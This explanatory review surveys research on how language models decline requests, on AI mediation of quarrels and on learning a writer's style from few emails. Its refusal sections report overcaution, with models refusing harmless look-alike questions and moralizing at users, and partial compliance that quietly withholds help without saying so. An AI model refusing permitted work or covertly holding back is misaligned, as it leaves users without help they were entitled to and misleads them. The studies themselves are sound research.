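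The reason given also determines who takes the blame, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. "I'm allergic to cats" puts the blame on the speaker, "My landlord doesn't allow pets" on an outside authority, and "You shouldn't leave a cat alone so often" on the neighbor, who will probably not ask again.

A model can't copy everything people do when they decline a request. Many of the usual excuses, such as having to visit a sister, would be lies if a model used them, and "I probably can't" might encourage a user to keep asking for something dangerous. But a model can apologize, acknowledge what the user wanted and suggest something else.

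### How current models decline

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests, in 14 categories, to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 replies. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time and declined 77% of the time. A safety filter blocked most of the rest. Among the replies that declined:

- 90% did so explicitly, and the others left the user to infer it.
- 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, while 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to help.
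- None contained a hedge, and about 3% led up to the refusal with an explanation.
- 55% offered to help with something else, and 39% went ahead and provided a safer alternative.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

Li and colleagues conclude that models protect their own standing as moral authorities to the user's detriment. However, they didn't compare the models' replies with human replies to the same requests. A person asked for help with a violent crime probably wouldn't hedge either, and few of us would want them to.

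Their criticism is more convincing for suicide and self-harm. The models showed more sympathy on these topics than on any others, but around 40% of their refusals still presented what the user was asking about as wrong. Under British clinical guidance, staff should be nonjudgmental with such patients, who may already be ashamed. Sympathy can also backfire. When a user asked how to injure someone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. The study counts this as concern for the user, but Li and colleagues note that the user might hear it as a diagnosis.

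GPT-5.5's labels closely matched those of human coders for apologies (kappa 0.93) and explicit refusals (0.88), but less closely for whether a reply steered the user toward a morally better course of action (0.59). A second model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, identified such steering in only 6 of the 20 replies where the human coders had seen it. The loss of apologies is therefore much better established than any change in subtler kinds of moralizing.

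### Which refusals people mind least

Li and colleagues didn't ask users how any of these refusals felt. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate replies to requests that sound neutral, such as one for classic jokes. Each request came with a motive to imagine. The participant might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. Everyone made eight requests, half of them with a bad motive, which produced 3,840 ratings. The replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, were of five types:

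- A direct refusal declines and stops there.
- An explained refusal adds the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general information without useful specifics, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
- Full compliance answers the request.

Each participant saw each of the four kinds of refusal once and full compliance four times.

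Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a bad motive. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. The imagined motive made almost no difference by itself, though participants reacted worse to refusals when playing a malicious user than when playing an innocent one. Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles, so this last result may be weak evidence about people who really mean harm.

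Partial compliance may succeed partly because users don't notice that the chatbot has avoided their request. A chatbot asked for classic jokes could describe what makes a joke last without telling one. A user who doesn't notice may well be happier than one who gets a refusal, but won't know to look elsewhere. The study ended each exchange after one reply, so users couldn't ask again and get another vague answer.

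Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine models they tested rarely used partial compliance. Five reward models and GPT-4o, used as a judge, often scored it lowest of the four kinds of refusal, although users had rated it highest. Preference training with those scores would make a model less likely to use the refusal that people mind least. But training on the users' ratings alone would be worse, since it would teach the model to help everyone with everything.

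Another way to soften a refusal is to ask a question first. One participant in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how AI might help creative writers by refusing them, thought that asking about the writer's motive would make a refusal "gentler." The researchers designed a version that asks about the motive and then refuses. This version could easily annoy a writer who had given a good answer.

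### The balloon and the house

An assistant has to know which requests to decline before it can decline them gracefully. A minimal-pair test checks this with two requests that use similar words but have different intent, such as "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" The assistant should decline the first and answer the second. A model that reacts only to the words "blow up" will treat both alike and get one wrong. The test needs harmless requests too, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

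XSTest, a widely used test of this kind, has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful requests, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Writing the harmless questions takes some care. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used a model to check that each harmless partner was benign, answerable and unlikely to be refused. The last condition made sense there because the study needed comparison prompts that models would answer. In a test of excessive caution, it would remove the most important questions, the harmless ones that models are likely to refuse.

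The joke request in Zheng and colleagues' study is a harder case. As with the father's birthday letters, the wording is the same whether the motive is good or bad.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used look-alike questions to test which part of a demonstrated refusal teaches a model which requests to refuse. They took 256 harmful requests with good refusals and split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and the reasons for refusing. They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on the phrase alone, the reasons alone or both, always adding the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. They used the same requests each time and kept the wording of each part as close to the original as possible.

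The experiments started from base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, so that earlier training in refusing requests would interfere less. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with requests on four tests after each kind of training, including several further variations. A good model would score high in the two columns for harmless requests and low in the two for harmful ones.

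| Replies in the safety training | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Phrase, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then phrase | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
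| One of 15 phrases, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |

The model trained on reasons alone answered 71% of XSTest's harmless questions. Putting the stock phrase before the same reasons cut this to 39%, which was worse than training on the phrase alone. Refusals in the original data usually also consist of a refusal followed by reasons. Of 256 replies that Kim and Kim sampled, 222 opened with a refusal and then explained it.

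When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts apologized, said it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm or damage, and advised caution when handling balloons. The model trained on reasons alone called it a fun activity for all ages and gave instructions. Both models declined to help blow up a house.

The reasons worked best when they named the request. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" shows a model more clearly which requests to decline than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal." Naming the request raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered from 66% to 80%, which still left one in five unanswered.

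Dropping the phrase made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. With reasons alone, Llama complied with 6% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 2% with both parts, and its rate on AdvBench didn't change. Mistral-7B, another small model, went from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, and reached 6% and 8% when the reasons named the request. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead, the rates for reasons alone and both parts differed by at most three percentage points. The two versions of Llama did about equally well on four tests with disguised harmful requests. For most topics, dropping the phrase seems worthwhile, but a developer might keep it where a single harmful answer could be disastrous.

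The result held for all four small models in the main experiment, for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and with up to 2,048 safety examples. It also held without fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim put a few demonstrations in the prompt. The length of the reasons doesn't explain the result. When they cut the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as the stock phrase, Llama answered 74% of the XSTest questions.

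But the grading may exaggerate the gap, because the judge was strict about half-hearted answers. When a model replied to a question about shooting a goal in football by apologizing for having no body and then giving tips, Kim and Kim counted this as a failure. Models trained on apologies are more likely to answer like that, and Kim and Kim compared the judge with human raters only on replies from a model trained on reasons alone. This probably can't account for a difference as large as 39% against 71%.

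### Why fifteen phrasings didn't fix it

The stock phrase seems to teach the model that an alarming word is enough reason to refuse. Kim and Kim tested which words mattered by blanking out parts of each question and measuring how much this changed the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. They inspected the results for 79 XSTest questions by hand. For the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words carried the meaning of the question in 78 cases. For the model trained on both the reasons and the stock phrase, they did so in only 7. The most influential word merely sounded risky in 48 of the other cases, and the influential words had little meaning in the remaining 24.

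One remedy is to vary the phrase. Kim and Kim wrote 15 refusals in formal, brief, empathetic and other styles, and put them in front of the same reasons. Llama then answered 55% of the XSTest questions, up from 39% but below the 71% it answered with no phrase. Results for the other models were mixed. Gemma-2-9B didn't improve on XSTest, and Mistral's compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%.

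All 15 phrases still refuse before the reply has addressed the request, so a model can learn to open with a refusal whenever a worrying word appears. Reasons are harder to write this way, because a model has to identify what the user wants to do before it can begin with "Counterfeiting money is illegal." If it reacted only to the worrying word in the balloon request, it would have to write that inflating balloons is illegal, which almost nothing in its training data supports. This explanation goes a little beyond the experiment, but it fits the better results from reasons that name the request.

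Even a friendly opening can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. When every reply in the reasons-only set began "Thank you for asking!", Llama's XSTest figure fell to 44%. Asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model thanked the user, warned that pipes can be "complex and potentially dangerous" and recommended a plumber. The version trained without the greeting suggested epoxy putty and explained how to apply it. Presumably, the model had learned to follow the greeting with a refusal.

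In the most direct test, Kim and Kim added the refusal phrase only to replies to requests containing one particular word. When they attached the phrase to "shoot," Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while its results for "drug," "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. The results for "money" are less clear. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase was attached to "money," but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was attached to any of the other words. With only 50 questions per word, the difference between 42% and 36% is three questions. The phrase can evidently become tied to a word, but some of its effect spreads to questions that don't contain that word.

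### Training on the help that remains possible

All of these demonstrations either answer a request or refuse it, but many requests don't fit either choice. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb.

OpenAI's older model o3 handled such questions inconsistently. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave it two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. This reverses the balloon test, since the information is the same and only the wording differs. A consistent model should treat both requests alike.

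Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge how dangerous a reply would be and to give whatever help they safely could. Asked how car thieves work, a model might describe well-known methods without giving instructions. Intent still matters, so a model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be fine to share.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model sees a request and OpenAI's written safety policy, then chooses a full answer, a limited answer, or a polite refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. A judge discards the unsafe replies. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the remaining replies and the reasoning behind them without seeing the policy.

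In the second stage, the model practices, and reward models score each reply for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous to provide in full. To illustrate with invented scores, a complete answer might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains what the model can't provide and offers a safe alternative might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Refusing is still better than giving the dangerous answer, but the reward is highest when the model finds something useful to offer. A clear, well-reasoned refusal also counts toward helpfulness.

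To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one to refuse. People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the versions on requests related to wrongdoing, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% for the other's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, and the rest were ties. Comparing GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, to o3 gave similar results, though those models differ in many other respects.

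In automated tests, the new version's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, since a bare refusal gets a 1 however appropriate it is. According to a footnote, the new version also gave unsafe replies slightly more often to malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, since its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful overall.

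The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a much less favorable conclusion after sending GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to give harmful replies and to continue risky conversations, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The group blamed safe completions, arguing that they prevent unsafe replies less effectively than the earlier refusals, as MLex reported in *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

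The test can't show that, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. But it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's results, because Yuan and colleagues tested requests about wrongdoing, sexual content, hate and private information, but not self-harm or eating disorders. Offering further help is courteous when the model can't fully answer someone's question about fireworks, but it may be a mistake when someone is looking for ways to eat less.

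*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The method is intended to make the model still refuse clearly, but also give an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Knowing where the line is and being tactful about it

Kim and Kim found that reasons helped models tell which requests to decline. They didn't study whether people would like the resulting refusals, and there is reason to doubt it. The model trained on reasons alone used the moralizing style that Li and colleagues complain about. It answered the question about the house with "It is highly illegal and dangerous," then urged the user to put safety first and follow the law.

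The most informative demonstrations of declining a request may be some of the least tactful. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" teaches a model to recognize counterfeiting because it is entirely about the request, but that can also make it sound like an accusation. People who want to spare a neighbor's feelings give a different kind of reason, such as "I'll be at my sister's," which softens the refusal because it has nothing to do with what the neighbor asked.

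Suppose a user asks for a former colleague's home address to send her a condolence card. One assistant replies, "Sharing a private address can lead to stalking and harassment, which are serious crimes." Another replies, "I can't help find her home address, but a card sent to her office should reach her. Would you like help with what to write?" Both assistants decline to find the address, so they would score the same on a minimal-pair test, even though only the first treats the user as a possible stalker.

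Safe completions would favor the second reply because it offers more help, but a more helpful reply isn't necessarily more tactful. Yuan and colleagues asked people which reply was more helpful and which better balanced helpfulness and safety, but not whether a refusal felt insulting. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's refusals became more judgmental between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, even as they offered more alternatives. OpenAI introduced safe completions during that period, but it also changed many other things. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) scores a refusal's relevance separately from its safety, giving a stock refusal the highest mark for safety and the lowest for relevance. But the relevance score measures how well a reply addresses the request, so a reply that lectures the user could still score well.

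To teach tact, a developer could collect replies from people who routinely turn down requests, such as pharmacists and receptionists, and have the recipients rate them. Many of the requests should come from users who mean no harm, since they have the most reason to resent an accusation. But if the replies all opened with the same polite phrase, the model might well learn to use it even for harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim's results suggest that a reply should address the particular request first and leave any apology until later. Llama answered 60% of the XSTest questions when the refusal phrase came last, compared with 39% when it came first.

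## Calming a conflict between people

An assistant mediating a quarrel between two people in a group chat needs to know when to step in as well as what to say. Most of the time it should stay silent, unlike when a user asks for help and expects a reply.

Suppose one flatmate messages another, "Could you do your dishes tonight?" and a mediator replies, "It sounds as if you both want a home you can relax in. What would help each of you?" The mediator has turned a request about dishes into a dispute. The same reply might help six messages later, when one flatmate has called the other a slob and the other has brought up the unpaid gas bill. It may be too late once someone has announced they are moving out.

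A collection of good mediators' sentences can't teach a model when to speak, because every example comes from a moment when somebody decided to speak. A model fine-tuned on it would learn to write such sentences but would never see a message that needed no mediator. A developer needs whole conversations, which also show when the mediator stayed silent.

Timing is hard for people as well. Wikipedia moderators interviewed for *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) first try to predict which discussions will turn nasty. Some found that a polite early comment often brings people back to the topic, but others had seen it backfire.

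### A dispute about heavy drinkers

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, built 1,661 dialogues between people from different countries, each with a model answer for both the timing and the wording. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote them in four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play characters who hold opposing values. They start with something harmless, such as choosing a gift.
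2. At a randomly chosen turn, a program gives the next speaker a hidden instruction to bring out the disagreement. The characters then continue, usually to turn ten.
3. The program returns to the conflict turn and discards everything after it. The model writes a mediator's message, and the characters continue from there.
4. For the 1,503 training dialogues, the researchers kept only messages that scored better than one written without special guidance. They didn't filter the 158 test dialogues.

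The hidden instruction specifies one of three attitudes from a theory by Milton Bennett, who studied how people respond to cultural difference. In denial, people don't notice the difference. In defense, they see "us" against "them." In minimization, they assume that everyone is the same underneath. Each attitude needs a different message. A question about shared concerns may calm someone in defense, but it would reinforce the view of someone who already insists that everyone is the same.

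In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore are choosing a housewarming present for their friend Laura. Ryan asks whether it's good that some of Laura's new neighbors drink heavily, and says that they can liven a place up. At turn 6, Mia answers, "No, that's not how it works," and calls heavy drinking immature and irresponsible. In the version without a mediator, they repeat themselves until Mia ends the conversation. In the other version, a mediator says, "I hear that you both care deeply about creating a positive living environment," and asks what makes a good neighbor. Mia still objects to heavy drinking, but she explains that a neighbor should consider other people's comfort and agrees that it's great to have fun.

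A model judge scores the change by placing each turn on Bennett's full scale: denial (0), defense (1), minimization (2), acceptance (3), adaptation (4) and integration (5). The first score is roughly the average rise over the rest of the conversation. Mia was at 1 before the mediator spoke, and the judge put all four later turns at 3, so this dialogue scores about 2. A change that lasts only one turn scores less.

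The second score uses the probabilities the judge assigns. Suppose the judge gives defense 80% and minimization 20% before the message, then minimization and acceptance 50% each afterward. The average position rises from 1.2 to 2.5, so the score is 1.3. When some probability moves up the scale and some moves down, the score is the total distance moved, with the same sign as the change in the average.

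These scores measure how the characters talk, since the characters had instructions not to change their minds. The scores are also rough. In the version without a mediator, the judge gave Ryan a 4 for a turn that mostly repeated his opinion. The characters also had instructions to end with "GOOD BYE!" once they had covered their topics, though Lee and colleagues take Mia's use of those words as a sign of how badly that version went. When people compared two mediated versions of a dialogue, they agreed with the scores 72% of the time about which had gone better.

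### Finding the right turn

Lee and colleagues asked six models to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct answer was always between turns 3 and 8, so guessing among those six turns would be right 17% of the time. The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, and averaged 25%. When they had to reason step by step, five of the six models did worse and the average fell to 16%.

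When the models were wrong, they usually chose a turn that was too early. Some of these choices may be defensible, since Mia says at turn 4 that heavy drinkers make her uncomfortable and Ryan contradicts her at turn 5. A human mediator might reasonably speak then, but the answer is turn 6 because the program inserted its instruction there. This doesn't justify all the early choices, because most of the models favored turns 2 to 4 wherever the quarrel broke out.

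The step-by-step test was also harder because the models had to decide at each turn without seeing the rest of the dialogue, whereas the direct question showed them all of it. The lower scores therefore don't show that reasoning itself did harm. None of the six models is newer than early 2025, so current ones may do better.

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the smaller models to decide after every turn whether to speak, and to write a message only if they chose to. Silence was correct about nine times as often as speaking, so a model could have scored well by never speaking. To prevent this, they gave nine times as much weight in training to the turns where speaking was right. Accuracy rose from 33% to 98% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22% to 97% for Gemma-2-9B and from 11% to 92% for Phi-3.5-mini.

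### Timing or stock phrases?

These results look less impressive given how the conflict turns were made. For denial and minimization, the hidden instruction included phrases the speaker had to use word for word. Characters in denial say things like "live and let live," and those in minimization say that "deep down, we are all the same." Mia's turn contains several phrases that the researchers list as typical of defense, including "Actually" and "Properly speaking," along with "NOT" in capitals. A model could find nearly all the conflict turns by learning to spot such phrases, without learning when a quarrel needs a mediator.

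Lee and colleagues checked whether the models had merely memorized the scenarios by retraining them without any dialogues involving China, Canada or Japan, then without one entire topic (tolerance of neighbors), and then without the five most common scenarios. On the missing topic and scenarios, Llama and Gemma still found the right turn 95% to 98% of the time. On the missing countries, Llama found it 84% of the time, Gemma 79% and Phi only 39%. The researchers attribute this drop to unfamiliar cultures, but removing those countries also removed 905 of the 1,661 dialogues, so the models had much less to learn from.

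None of these checks removed the stock phrases. A better check would reword the conflict turns, or have a friendly character say "live and let live" about someone's taste in curtains. It would also help to know how well a simple program does on the test by searching for the phrases. If it got 95%, the test would provide very little evidence about timing.

The step-by-step prompt listed several of the phrases and told the untrained models to wait for the turn where they appeared, but the models still spoke too soon. Fine-tuning may have taught them mainly to wait for the cue.

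The evidence on wording is also mixed. In dialogues where a model picked the right turn both before and after training, a model judge rated how closely its messages followed the recommended approach. The rating rose after training from 2.9 to 4.7 out of 5 for Llama and from 3.1 to 4.2 for Gemma, with no clear change for Phi. But the characters' attitudes improved only slightly more than before training, and the difference could be due to chance.

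The attitude scores can also be higher when a mediator speaks at the wrong time. If the mediator speaks before the conflict turn, the program never inserts the quarrel, and the characters keep getting along. Untrained Gemma averaged 0.99 when it spoke at the wrong turn and 0.66 when it spoke at the right one.

### Speaking up too often

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated disputes based on 40 real ones, and scored timing separately from results. The timing score depends on how soon the mediator speaks after agreement drops. A mediator gets 100 for speaking at once, 80 for waiting two turns, and 0 for staying silent for ten turns, so one that spoke constantly would get a perfect score. The two models with the best timing scores, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, were among the worst at bringing the parties together, because they interrupted too often to little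 effect.

The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced the disagreement that remained without a mediator by about a third. The best time to intervene also depended on the dispute. Early messages helped most when the parties were competitive or volatile, and later messages helped most when there were three parties or a long history, perhaps because a summary is more useful once there is more to summarize. A model that had learned to intervene at a particular turn would do badly on one kind of dispute or the other.

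### Telling a model how to calm people

Developers can also tell a model how to behave. Nonviolent communication, a method devised by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg, teaches people to describe what happened without judging it, say how they feel, identify what they need and make a request. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) turns this method into a prompt with seven principles. The principles include avoiding guesses about other people's motives, acknowledging feelings without endorsing blame, and asking questions before giving advice when important details are missing.

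The assistant in this study talks to only one party, such as a manager who is angry with an employee, and replies to every message, so the experiment tests what to say but not when to say it. Three small models each played the assistant in 500 scenarios, with and without the prompt. Three models played the user, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, also played the assistant. Sun and colleagues labeled the users low, medium or high in resistance according to how firmly they held to their complaint. A model judge scored each user's change from −2 (much angrier) to 2 (much calmer). The table shows the average score without the prompt, then with it.

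| Assistant | Low resistance | Medium resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02, 1.11 | 0.50, 0.66 | −0.53, −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.05, 1.23 | 0.20, 0.39 | −0.69, −0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.19, 1.35 | 0.75, 0.86 | −1.15, −0.93 |

The prompt helped in all nine combinations, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, but the most resistant users still tended to end up angrier. With Llama as the assistant, the share of conversations with these users that escalated fell from 64% to 56%. The share that stalled rose from 11% to 17%, while the share that calmed down rose only from 24% to 27%. The pattern was similar for Qwen, but with Mistral, calm conversations increased more than stalled ones. In ratings by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt also reduced escalation, but calm conversations increased more than stalled ones with all three assistants.

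The example that Sun and colleagues publish is not very convincing. They count the manager's conversation as a clear success with the prompt and a failure without it. But the manager says in the conversation without the prompt that they don't want to seem to be attacking or blaming the employee, while their last question in the one with the prompt is how to make sure the employee understands the consequences. A reader could easily find the two conversations equally calm.

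The prompt also tells the assistant not to judge who is right. That instruction suits an argument about a missed deadline, but not a conversation with someone whose partner hits them.

### Model and human mediators in online quarrels

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had models write mediating messages for 737 hostile Reddit threads and compared them with messages by trained people. The models' messages were harder to read and much longer. The trained people asked more questions and addressed the participants as "you" more often, while the models kept to neutral or collective wording.

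Whether this makes the models worse is unclear. The word "you" can sound like an accusation during a quarrel, and nobody asked the participants which messages they preferred. The human messages also came from an earlier collection, so the two sets dealt with different quarrels. Still, a long, formal message is easy for an angry person to skip.

Li and colleagues also simulated how the Reddit users would have replied. They report that mediation made the simulated users less toxic but hardly less argumentative. That may be a good outcome, since people can keep disagreeing without insulting each other.

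### Studies with real people

Simulated disputants may respond to a mediator more readily than people do, a weakness they share with simulated help-seekers. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small model rated the need to step in from 1 to 10 after each message, and a larger model wrote an intervention if the rating was above 7. The AI mediator's instructions listed reasons to intervene, such as personal attacks, deadlock and misunderstanding, so its timing came from a description rather than demonstrations.

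Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or without a mediator at the points where the AI would have stepped in. But a model rated the emotion, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness. The calmer messages also didn't clearly lead to more settlements. Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, differences small enough to be due to chance.

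*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat program with real couples. The program held back aggressive messages and privately showed the sender a note. One version only notified the sender that it had detected verbal aggression. A neutral version suggested how to rephrase the message using nonviolent communication. A warm version did the same in a friendly tone and rewarded revisions with points and a thumbs-up. All three interrupted at the same moment, which makes it easier to see what the wording added.

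Thirty-one people argued about topics the researchers had assigned, both with each version of the program and without it. The bare warning made no significant difference. People reported communicating better with either of the other two versions than without the program, and with the warm version they also reported more reflection and understanding of their partner. Fourteen people then used the program for their own quarrels over four weeks. The brief, neutral version had an advantage in these quarrels because some people were too angry to read the longer, warmer messages. This part of the study was too small for statistics, and all the ratings in the study came from people who could see which version they were using.

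*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It recruited 893 Reddit users after moderators had removed their toxic comments. Chatbots talked privately with them about their behavior, using approaches such as storytelling or encouraging reflection, while a control group had no such conversation. About a fifth of the users who talked to a chatbot reflected on what they had done (38% with the best approach), and some expressed remorse. But none of the approaches significantly changed how toxic their comments were over the next month. The chatbots ran on models from 2023 and early 2024, and the conversations took place after the quarrel, so a better model that intervened during it might do more. Still, a judge who saw only the transcripts, as in the simulations, would probably have counted many of these conversations as successes.

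## Learning one person's way of writing from a few examples

Wording is much of the skill in drafting an email for a user to send, whereas copying the wording of good examples can get in the way of learning to comfort someone or calm a quarrel. One person wanted to email a friend about a film, and GPT-4 drafted a polite message praising the "top-notch" acting in *Inception*. The person discarded it and wrote an email headed "WTF even happens in Tenet?", saying they had watched the film three times and still had no idea, but kept rewatching it for the special effects.

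Few people could describe their own style well enough for a model to reproduce it, but most can supply a few emails. The film email comes from *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DITTO, a way to train a model on fewer than ten demonstrations. The conference version is called *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2025).

### Why plain imitation struggles

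During supervised fine-tuning, a model with billions of adjustable numbers can soon predict every word of four emails without learning anything that helps it write a fifth. This is called overfitting. One of the DITTO researchers wrote an example email that invited lab mates out for ice cream and ended "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone." An overfitted model might end an email about the budget the same way. Stopping training early reduces this risk, but the model then learns less.

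Fine-tuning also gives the model no examples of what to avoid, such as a complete email in its own usual style marked as wrong. If it begins a new email with "I hope this message finds you well," it is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and it is likely to return to its usual style. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a general problem with learning only from recorded behavior, because errors compound once the learner leaves the situations in the recordings.

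Results can vary widely from one writer to another. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten students, using seven of that student's texts. GPT-4 then compared the methods two at a time, judging which had produced text closer to the student's real writing. Fine-tuning won 18% of its comparisons for one student and 86% for another. The win rate of another method, DITTO, ranged only from 58% to 82%.

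### How DITTO makes its own comparisons

DITTO gets around the shortage of examples by using the model's own attempts as examples of what to avoid:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorizes them.
2. Have the model write several replies to each demonstrated task. The researchers used ten.
3. Rank each demonstration above all of these replies and above replies from earlier versions of the model. Rank later versions' replies above earlier ones'.
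4. Train the model on pairs drawn from this ranking.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

Seven demonstrations with ten replies each give 70 comparisons in the first round, and nobody has to judge them. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current reply, 20% compare a demonstration with an older reply, and 10% compare a newer reply with an older one. The older replies stop the model from returning to mistakes it has already unlearned. In one test, leaving out the pairs that compare demonstrations with older replies lowered DITTO's win rate from 70.1% to 63.6%. When the researchers generated all the model's replies at the start, the win rate fell to 57.3%.

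Step 4 uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Its score for a reply *y* to a task *x* depends on how much more probable the reply has become since step 1:

*s*(*y*) = *α* log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*ref(*y* | *x*)].

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training writes the reply, *π*ref is the probability that a frozen copy from step 1 writes it, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. If *y*w is the better reply and *y*l the worse one, the loss that training tries to reduce is

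*L* = −log *σ*(*s*(*y*w) − *s*(*y*l)),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). This is the same formula that turned two scores into the chance that a judge prefers one reply.

Suppose the user's email and the model's attempt are each 100 tokens long, and *α* is 0.05, the value in the researchers' main tests. At first both scores are 0, so the predicted chance that the user's email is better is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training then makes each token of the user's email about 10.5% more probable. Unlike fine-tuning, it also makes each token of the model's attempt about 9.5% less probable. Over 100 tokens, the logarithms add up to roughly 10 for the user's email and −10 for the model's attempt. Multiplying by *α* gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

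The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so it would also fall if both emails became less probable, as long as the probability of the model's attempt fell faster. When the researchers updated the frozen copy every round, the win rate dropped from 70.1% to 45.8%, which they attribute to overfitting.

### Sixteen people and their emails

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter for a user study. Each person chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, they wrote two demonstrations per task, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they wished. For the other two, they compared emails from five methods, which produced a total of 320 preferences. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other four methods in which users preferred its email.

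| Method | Model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Mistral 7B | 60.1% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4 | 48.1% |
| The user's own prompt | GPT-4 | 44.2% |
| The task alone | GPT-4 | 25.0% |

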